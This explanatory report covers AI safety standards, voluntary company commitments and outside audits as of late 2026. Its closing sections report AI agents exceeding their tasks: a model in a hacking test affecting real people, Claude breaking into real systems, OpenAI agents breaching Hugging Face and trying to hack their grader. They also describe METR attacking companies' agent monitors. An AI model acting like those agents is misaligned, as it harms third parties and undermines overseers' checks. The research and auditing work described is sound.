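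Two months later, California's SB 53 gave the technique a legal basis in the United States. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Forum's report is an obvious source for those best practices. A method from a company's research can therefore become part of a legal duty without any formal standards body approving it. At that time, neither the main international committee on AI standards nor its European counterpart had published a standard for testing dangerous capabilities. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One of those choices is how strictly to interpret "industry-consensus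 best practices".

### Who is in the room

The bodies that might turn such a method into a standard differ in who takes part, who makes the decision and who pays.

| Body | Who takes part | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that build frontier models | The member companies | The members, through fees |
| ISO and IEC | Delegations from national standards bodies | Countries, with one vote each | National bodies, and the delegates' employers |
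| CEN and CENELEC | Delegations from European national standards bodies | Countries, with more weight for larger ones | National bodies, the delegates' employers and the EU |
| NIST and its AI centre, CAISI | US officials, who consult companies and the public | US officials | US taxpayers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government researchers, with access that companies grant | UK officials | UK taxpayers |

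Amazon and Meta joined the Forum's four founders in 2024. The Forum can work quickly because its members have similar problems and can discuss sensitive details in private. Outsiders may advise it, but a university or a consumer group can't become a member and vote against a weak method.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. A draft international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. Companies can't vote, but their employees often sit in national delegations, and a multinational may have staff in several. Volunteers from charities usually have to find their own time and travel money. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that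 more than half the members of the European AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies.

These committees are slow, and much of their work concerns other matters. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems, with policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. It does not define how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. At the European Commission's request, CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies, began with standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

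Government institutes depend least on companies for money but still need them for access to unreleased models. On 5 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This helps evaluators learn what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

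A month later, in his order on voluntary reviews, Trump told federal agencies to develop benchmarks for models' hacking abilities, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order gave CAISI no role, although the work seems to suit it. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, wouldn't tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why it was left out.

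The government then worked out its review methods with the companies in private. In July it was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that officials discussed the framework for vetting models with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August. The White House planned to share the details only with the companies it had selected, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). It is sensible to keep the test questions secret, since a published hacking test may end up in a model's training data, but officials could still publish the procedure and the passing score. Keeping the whole framework private stopped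 independent researchers from looking for its flaws and left smaller developers unable to prepare for it.

### How the EU wrote its Code

The EU tried to prevent both the companies and its own officials from controlling the drafting of the Code. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to chair four working groups. One was Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

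Model developers also got separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, complained in April 2025 that this gave the largest companies privileged access. The chairs had good reason to consult the developers, who would have to carry out the tests and knew what the tests cost. But critics had little chance to challenge what the companies said in those workshops.

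Companies objected most to the rules on copyright, disclosure and outside testing. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in February 2025 that the draft contained unworkable requirements. When Meta refused to sign in July, he wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, but warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

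Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI also signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and said that other parts would harm innovation. That chapter contains the tests for catastrophic dangers, which xAI evidently found easier to accept than the rules on copyright and transparency. A company that refused to sign still had to obey the AI Act, but would have to show in some other way that it complied.

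### Did the companies standardise what they already did?

If companies had written their existing practices into the Code, its list of dangers should have moved towards the ones they already tested for. The table compares the Code's first and final versions with the usual tests, which the Frontier Model Forum described in the period between the two versions.

| Danger | First draft, November 2024 | Usual industry tests, April 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
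|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Yes | Assessment required |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Yes | Assessment required |
| Loss of human control | Listed | At some companies | Assessment required |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Yes | Covered under loss of control |
| Manipulation of people | Listed | Not mentioned | Assessment required |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Not mentioned | Off the required list |

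Discrimination fits the charge, since companies did not usually test for it as a catastrophic risk and it dropped off the list. Several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act protested in March 2025, when the third draft made assessing such risks optional. Lobbying is not the only possible reason for the change, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can also discriminate when screening job applicants.

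OpenAI, however, removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, and the Code it signed three months later still requires companies to assess harmful manipulation. The Code also covers several subjects that the Forum's report leaves out, including whether safeguards work, how to watch for harm after release and how outsiders should assess a model. It requires an independent evaluation before release, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The second exception could become a loophole if few evaluators are available, but companies lobbied against outside testing and failed to have it removed.

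The Code is also meant to keep current practice from becoming the most that companies have to do. Signatories have to use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that developers accept among themselves. A company therefore can't defend an old test just by pointing out that its rivals use it too. But someone still has to decide what counts as state of the art, and most of the people who could judge that work for the companies or have worked with them.

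The charge looks stronger when a company proposes a standard by itself, as OpenAI did when it suggested measuring AI progress by perplexity. The Frontier Model Forum had already listed perplexity among the things developers can measure during training, so companies could comply with a limit based on it with little extra work. Such a limit might miss some dangerous skills.

A standard that copies what leading companies do can still be useful, because it applies to companies that do less and makes it harder for the leaders to drop a test that becomes inconvenient. But it does little about dangers that no company has a good test for yet.

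### What the promised meetings have produced

By early December 2026, the White House Accord's promise of regular meetings on standards had led to deadlines but no shared technical standard.

The administration first set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord, while another official began building a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, but the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

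On 3 December, officials met the six signatories and agreed on dates. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

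The companies had earlier given no dates, so this is progress. But the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that signatories committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which doesn't require the six companies to adopt the same standards. An auditor may also start work a month before there are any standards to check against, and the company being audited will write them.

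The deadlines also don't cover what qualifies someone to audit a frontier model. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) described a giant loophole in the accord and asked who audits the auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, so stricter rules on auditors' qualifications could bring it business. Her question is still a good one, because an accounting firm could confirm that a company followed its procedure for testing a model's hacking skills without noticing that the test was too easy.

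The meetings have also left out many of the people a standard would protect. Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and providers of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But accounts of the December meeting mention only officials and the six companies.

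### A standards body of their own

Before they signed the accord, three of those companies had started on a more ambitious project, a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the work with Anthropic and Google on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

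The planned authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. It could fill some of the gaps in the accord, but the companies being audited would have founded the organisation that certifies their auditors. The plan is again based on FINRA, which answers to a federal agency and which brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would have no such supervisor and that its founders have not explained how it would enforce its standards.

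Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. So the lack of a supervisor does not by itself show that the companies wanted to avoid one.

Their rivals may still suffer. The authority would decide which models count as frontier models and need testing. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face the first round of assessments, but might have to meet the standards later. Some people in the industry feared that these developers would have little say in rules that could eventually shut them out. The authority's founders could reduce that risk by giving these developers votes before the authority writes its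 first standard.

Independent scientists might also help, though few people have the right experience. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some candidates had not yet been approached. METR evaluates frontier models, so Barnes could end up advising a body that certifies METR or its competitors.

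The government could still play a larger role. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* argues that self-regulation can work, but that safety and public trust also require the government and other affected groups to take part.

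### Standards that companies can meet

Companies have a good argument against stricter standards, which is that a standard protects no one if nobody can carry it out. Suppose a rule required a full uplift study before every release. If the study took three months and a company released a model every two months, the company would have to delay its models, break the rule or run a token study with a handful of volunteers. The Forum's approach of starting with quick tests lets evaluators save the slow ones for models that might be dangerous.

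Very precise standards can also become obsolete. The Forum's 2025 report listed SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, as a common test of whether models can work autonomously. Less than a year later, OpenAI said a refined version had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*). A standard that required a certain score on that test would have become misleading almost as soon as companies adopted it. A safer standard would specify how to choose a test, how hard evaluators must try to bring out a model's abilities, and when to replace a test that has become too easy.

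Companies sometimes say a test is impossible when they mean it would delay a release. A company could run a three-month study, for example, if it were willing to release models less often. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk is acceptable, which is not a technical question. Standard-writers also need a way to check claims that a test is technically impossible. The UK AI Security Institute has some of the necessary experience, since it runs its own evaluations and has published Inspect, free software for other evaluators. In the United States, CAISI could do the same job, but some members of the group planning the companies' standards authority doubted that it had the resources to keep up with frontier models. Without those resources, it would have to rely on the companies to say which tests are possible.

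## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

The first deadlines under the White House Accord fall on 31 December 2026, so nobody yet knows whether its six signatories will keep it. But all six had signed at least one of two earlier agreements. In July 2023, leading AI companies made commitments to President Biden's White House. In May 2024, a more international group signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

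### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. Some of the eight commitments are much easier to test than others:

| Subject | Promise | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|
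| Attack testing | Have staff and outsiders probe models for dangerous abilities | Partly, if the company publishes who tested what |
| Sharing information | Tell governments and other companies about dangers | Rarely, because the exchanges are private |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Rarely, without access to the company |
| Outside reports | Reward people who find flaws | Yes, because a reward scheme has to be public to work |
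| Labelling | Help people recognise AI-made sound and images | Yes |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | Yes, though the promise has no deadline |
| Harm to society | Empower safety teams, advance privacy, protect children | Hardly, because almost any effort could count |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer | Hardly, for the same reason |

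Companies could also dispute which models the commitments covered. The July version applied to models more powerful overall than the industry's best, so a company could argue that its new model was not powerful enough to be covered. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues, and Trump did not cancel them when he revoked Biden's order on AI.

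Sixteen companies signed the commitments in Seoul. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. By February 2025, the list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had grown to 20 organisations.

The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Anyone could check whether a company had met that deadline. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. This promise mattered more, but each company would decide for itself how much risk was intolerable,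 so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach.

### What the scoring studies found

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offered rewards for finding flaws. Two of them separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

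The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum publishes guidance that may help its members comply, but the commitments also fit those companies' businesses best, so they might have scored well without the guidance.

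All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. All 16 also belonged to a forum for sharing safety information, a consortium run by the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Labelling had the highest average score, at 92%, but the eight companies that made no sound or image models passed by default. The other eight averaged 84%.

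Companies scored lowest on security for model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports are too low to produce that figure.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero.

A zero meant only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might have kept its promise without announcing it, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, so the low scores for security are weak evidence of broken promises. The low scores for rewards are stronger evidence, because a reward scheme can't work unless people know about it.

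The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse material.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more recent and covers more than promises. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, it uses public information and material from the companies to grade nine companies in six categories, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both Cs, and that xAI, DeepSeek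 and Mistral got Fs. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, but a panel of academics and governance experts assigns the grades. Not answering the institute's survey also affects a company's grade, and only five of the eight companies answered it for the previous edition, Fortune (2025) reported. A bad grade doesn't show that a company broke a commitment. DeepSeek received a failing grade but had signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. Mistral came last even though it had signed the Seoul commitments.

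*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what companies have promised. Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. They based the criteria partly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, which the researchers accept may be natural in a young field. Their more serious criticism is that many commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has kept them. A company with such a framework is unlikely to be caught breaking it, so the lack of known violations is weak evidence that it has kept its commitments.

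### Late reports and missed deadlines

The evidence on the Seoul deadline is clearer. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, and GovAI also counted twelve in March 2026. By those counts, at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published a qualifying framework a year after the deadline.

Elon Musk's xAI published a draft of its framework in time for the Paris summit and said it would finish the framework within three months. It published the final version after six months, in August 2025.

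Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a more serious dispute. Google released the model to the public in March 2025, calling it its most intelligent yet, but took about three weeks to publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests. It explained that the first release had been experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. A safety report is most useful before people start using a model, and the public was already using this one, even if the release was experimental. Google could reply that it had promised to publish reports, but not by a particular date.

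OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. This was a reasonable defence under the wording of the July 2023 commitments, because OpenAI already had more capable models. The case also shows how much a company can exclude from its commitments by deciding which of its models count as frontier models.

Companies and governments have also disagreed in practice about outside testing. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government's AI institute test models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet provided that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Later that year, the institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, so at least some of the access came late.

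Some breaches become known only because the company admits them. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported four shortfalls. These included finishing one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and omitting from other tests basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Its remedy for three of the four included rewriting the policy, which extended the three-month interval to six. A few days' delay probably did little harm, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it, but the same delay would not break the new rule.

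### Anthropic's promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company with a framework of this kind when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to stop if its models became too capable for its protections. Its most important change was to drop that promise in February 2026, before the condition for stopping had been met.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | What it could do if rivals were less careful |
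|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to meet its own safety procedures | Rivals' dangerous models were no excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | If a model in training became as capable as one needing stronger security, until that security was in place | Lower its required safeguards, if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
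| February 2026 | No general promise; it would delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors | Go ahead without the strongest safeguards, which became recommendations for the whole industry |

The early wording was emphatic. Anthropic (2023) wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling" or delay releases. That year the company told the British government, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that this was perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy and that it was adopting the whole policy unilaterally. The exception for rivals grew later. By *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company could lower its safeguards if, because of a less careful rival, Anthropic itself added little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. This exception was in a footnote, while the body of the policy still read "we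 will pause training".

Anthropic had already withdrawn a smaller promise. Its policy sorted protections into numbered AI Safety Levels, and in 2023 the company promised to define level 4 before training a model that needed level 3. In March 2025 it dropped this promise, explaining that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections. By then it had described some abilities that would require level 4 protections, but not the protections themselves.

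Eight days before that release, Anthropic also narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the dangers in question depended little on a few employees stealing a model. The argument may be right, but the timing made it look as though Anthropic had adjusted the standard to what it could meet. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published that month, made the broader charge stated in its title.

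Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the larger change in February, mainly that stopping alone could let less careful rivals take the lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME, "We felt that it wouldn't actually help anyone" (quoted in Futurism).

The company had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Most of the quick tests of biological knowledge had become too easy for its models, and a longer laboratory trial was inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but such ambiguous evidence was unlikely to persuade them, and governments had been slow to act anyway. The company added that it might be unable to achieve some of the strongest protections alone. RAND describes its highest level of security for AI models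 as "currently not possible".

The most revealing of Anthropic's reasons, which GovAI also mentions, is that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt expensive protections or even pause. This is a good argument against the old policy, but it is also an argument for letting someone outside the company decide. Anthropic's new policy still leaves most of those decisions to Anthropic.

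The company did not weaken its existing protections, and it promised more disclosure. It said it would publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it used only internally. It would also publish a list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments", and grade itself on them. It promised to try to match any rival's more effective safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost.

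### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

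Many replies came from people who had believed that. One wrote in the discussion of Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that he should hold it accountable. He thought a company that can change a commitment at any time has not made one. Another critic said people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky had not worked at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

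The first policy supports the critics on one point, which is that Anthropic had already considered competition in 2023. It decided then that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". By 2026 it was giving the same worry as a reason to keep going.

GovAI published a more sympathetic assessment by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, whose first reaction had been negative. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would not honour. They thought that if Anthropic had kept the old policy and used its exception, it would have been tempted to understate its own contribution to the danger. They still worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse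 to weaken their own commitments. They also thought that a company that blames competition should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so, most clearly in Amodei's November proposals.

Anthropic had not yet faced the situation it was worried about, and it revised the policy openly and by the procedure it had set, so in that narrow sense it broke no promise. But a promise to stop is only needed when a company has strong reasons to continue, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it thought it would soon be in that position. Anyone who had relied on the promise could no longer do so. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed and which have no obvious exception for a company whose rivals are ahead.

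### Changes at OpenAI and Google

Reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, made no exception for cases where rivals were less careful. The company added one in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, but OpenAI still promises to halt development at the highest threshold. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, raised the possibility of pausing development if a model reached a threshold before the necessary protections were ready. Under the 2026 version, a lack of safeguards against misuse can delay a release but not training. Google DeepMind had less to withdraw than Anthropic did because its first framework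 already allowed alternatives to a halt.

OpenAI also made an unusually precise promise in July 2023. It said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, and people familiar with its work told reporters that it had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research teams, but it published no accounts of how it used its computers, so outsiders could not check whether those teams received the rest of the promised computing power.

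Several companies also reversed promises about military work. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models and gradually abandoned the bans between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its rules in January 2024, and Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. People disagree about whether these reversals made the world less safe, since democracies may need AI to defend themselves. The reversals are clearer evidence about whether companies keep their promises, because the companies gave up the bans as defence contracts became more attractive.

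### Which promises companies keep

Companies most reliably keep promises that require little of them or help their business. They publish what their models can do, join forums and support shared methods of labelling AI-made images. They do worse when keeping a promise means inviting criticism from outsiders or reserving scarce computing power for safety.

Even expensive promises have had some effect, however. Anthropic built stronger filters and security for level 3 partly because its policy required them, and switched them on in 2025 even though it could not be sure that its model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's highest threshold contributed to its pause in August 2026. These companies could afford the protections and still compete. Companies have a worse record on promises that might make them fall behind, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all now leave themselves some room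 to accept more risk if their rivals do. A company can also do more than it has promised. Anthropic stopped some training in the summer of 2026, months after it had withdrawn its general promise to do so.

Companies often act on precise promises with dates, though sometimes late. Twelve companies published frameworks after Seoul, and xAI finished its own after missing its deadline. Critics could point to a missing document, and the company could respond by publishing it. A promise to "empower" a safety team has no such clear test, and only two of the 16 White House signatories showed that they had kept it. OpenAI's 20% pledge was precise, but nobody outside the company could check it.

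There is less evidence on whether checking makes companies keep their promises, because few of these promises came with any checks. The White House created no system for monitoring its commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on their compliance six months after signing. Such a report would need to list any changes to the promises. Anthropic's current policy no longer includes its 2023 promise to stop, so comparing the company's conduct only with that policy would not reveal any breach of the promise.

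## Can outsiders check what a company promises?

The researchers who scored companies on their 2023 White House commitments had only public documents to work from. Since then, some companies have let outsiders test models before release, read internal reports and, since the autumn of 2026, work in their offices. What an assessor can see determines which promises the assessor can check:

| What the assessor sees | Promises the assessor can check | What the assessor can miss |
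|---|---|---|
| Published documents | To publish a safety framework, test results or a reward scheme | Whether staff follow the documents |
| The finished model | To keep a model from misbehaving or helping with an attack | How the company trained and used the model before the test |
| Internal records | To base safety decisions on sound evidence | Anything the company leaves out, on purpose or by mistake |
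| Daily work inside the company | To test on time, report incidents or stop a training run | Meetings and messages closed to the assessor |

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested a finished model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report in August, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic to disclose what happened. But testing a finished model can't show whether a company skipped an earlier test or ran the model for months without monitoring it.

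Internal records can help answer those questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It covered the AI agents that the companies use internally. METR also tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's system, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR reported that both attempts uncovered new weaknesses. Nobody could have found these by testing a released model.

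Companies don't always know what is in their own records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a fourth case, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An outside check can therefore be useful even before the assessor reads anything, because the company has to look at its own records again.

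### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's August risk report is the clearest test of what internal records add to an outside check. The 186-page risk report covers February to July. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models "low", up from "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes three main claims: its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed, and its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment.

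In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and put less weight on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. This makes their agreement less reassuring. Each new model is likely to be more capable, so the main reason to think the risk is low will weaken, and Anthropic will have to rely more on the evidence that METR found inadequate.

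The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report. These led them to think that the company's monitoring, one of its main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues based it entirely on the internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its evidence without examining the underlying records. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented.

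METR had criticised Anthropic before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several supporting claims weak. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic later gave METR more access, which suggests that it will tolerate criticism, at least when the critic agrees that the overall risk is low, but nobody has yet seen how it would treat a review that found a high risk.

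### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

Outsiders can also investigate after something goes wrong. In late August 2026, METR published what it calls a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Amodei linked to it when he described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading their work.

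On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incident before a US Senate subcommittee (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). His testimony gave legislators and OpenAI's competitors an account of the breach from someone outside OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in how people understood it.

However, METR was studying the agents, and finding out whether managers kept their promises takes a different kind of inquiry. The allegation that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings and rushed its testing came from the New York Times. To check it, an investigator would need to read internal messages and question the people who made the decisions. An investigation also can't start until someone knows about an incident, and when agents run inside a company, usually only the company knows.

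### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to notice problems earlier. In September 2026, Amodei gave them the job of checking whether a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments. The job also included reporting incidents and helping to assess how the company trains its models, as well as the finished products.

Six days later, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack new models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

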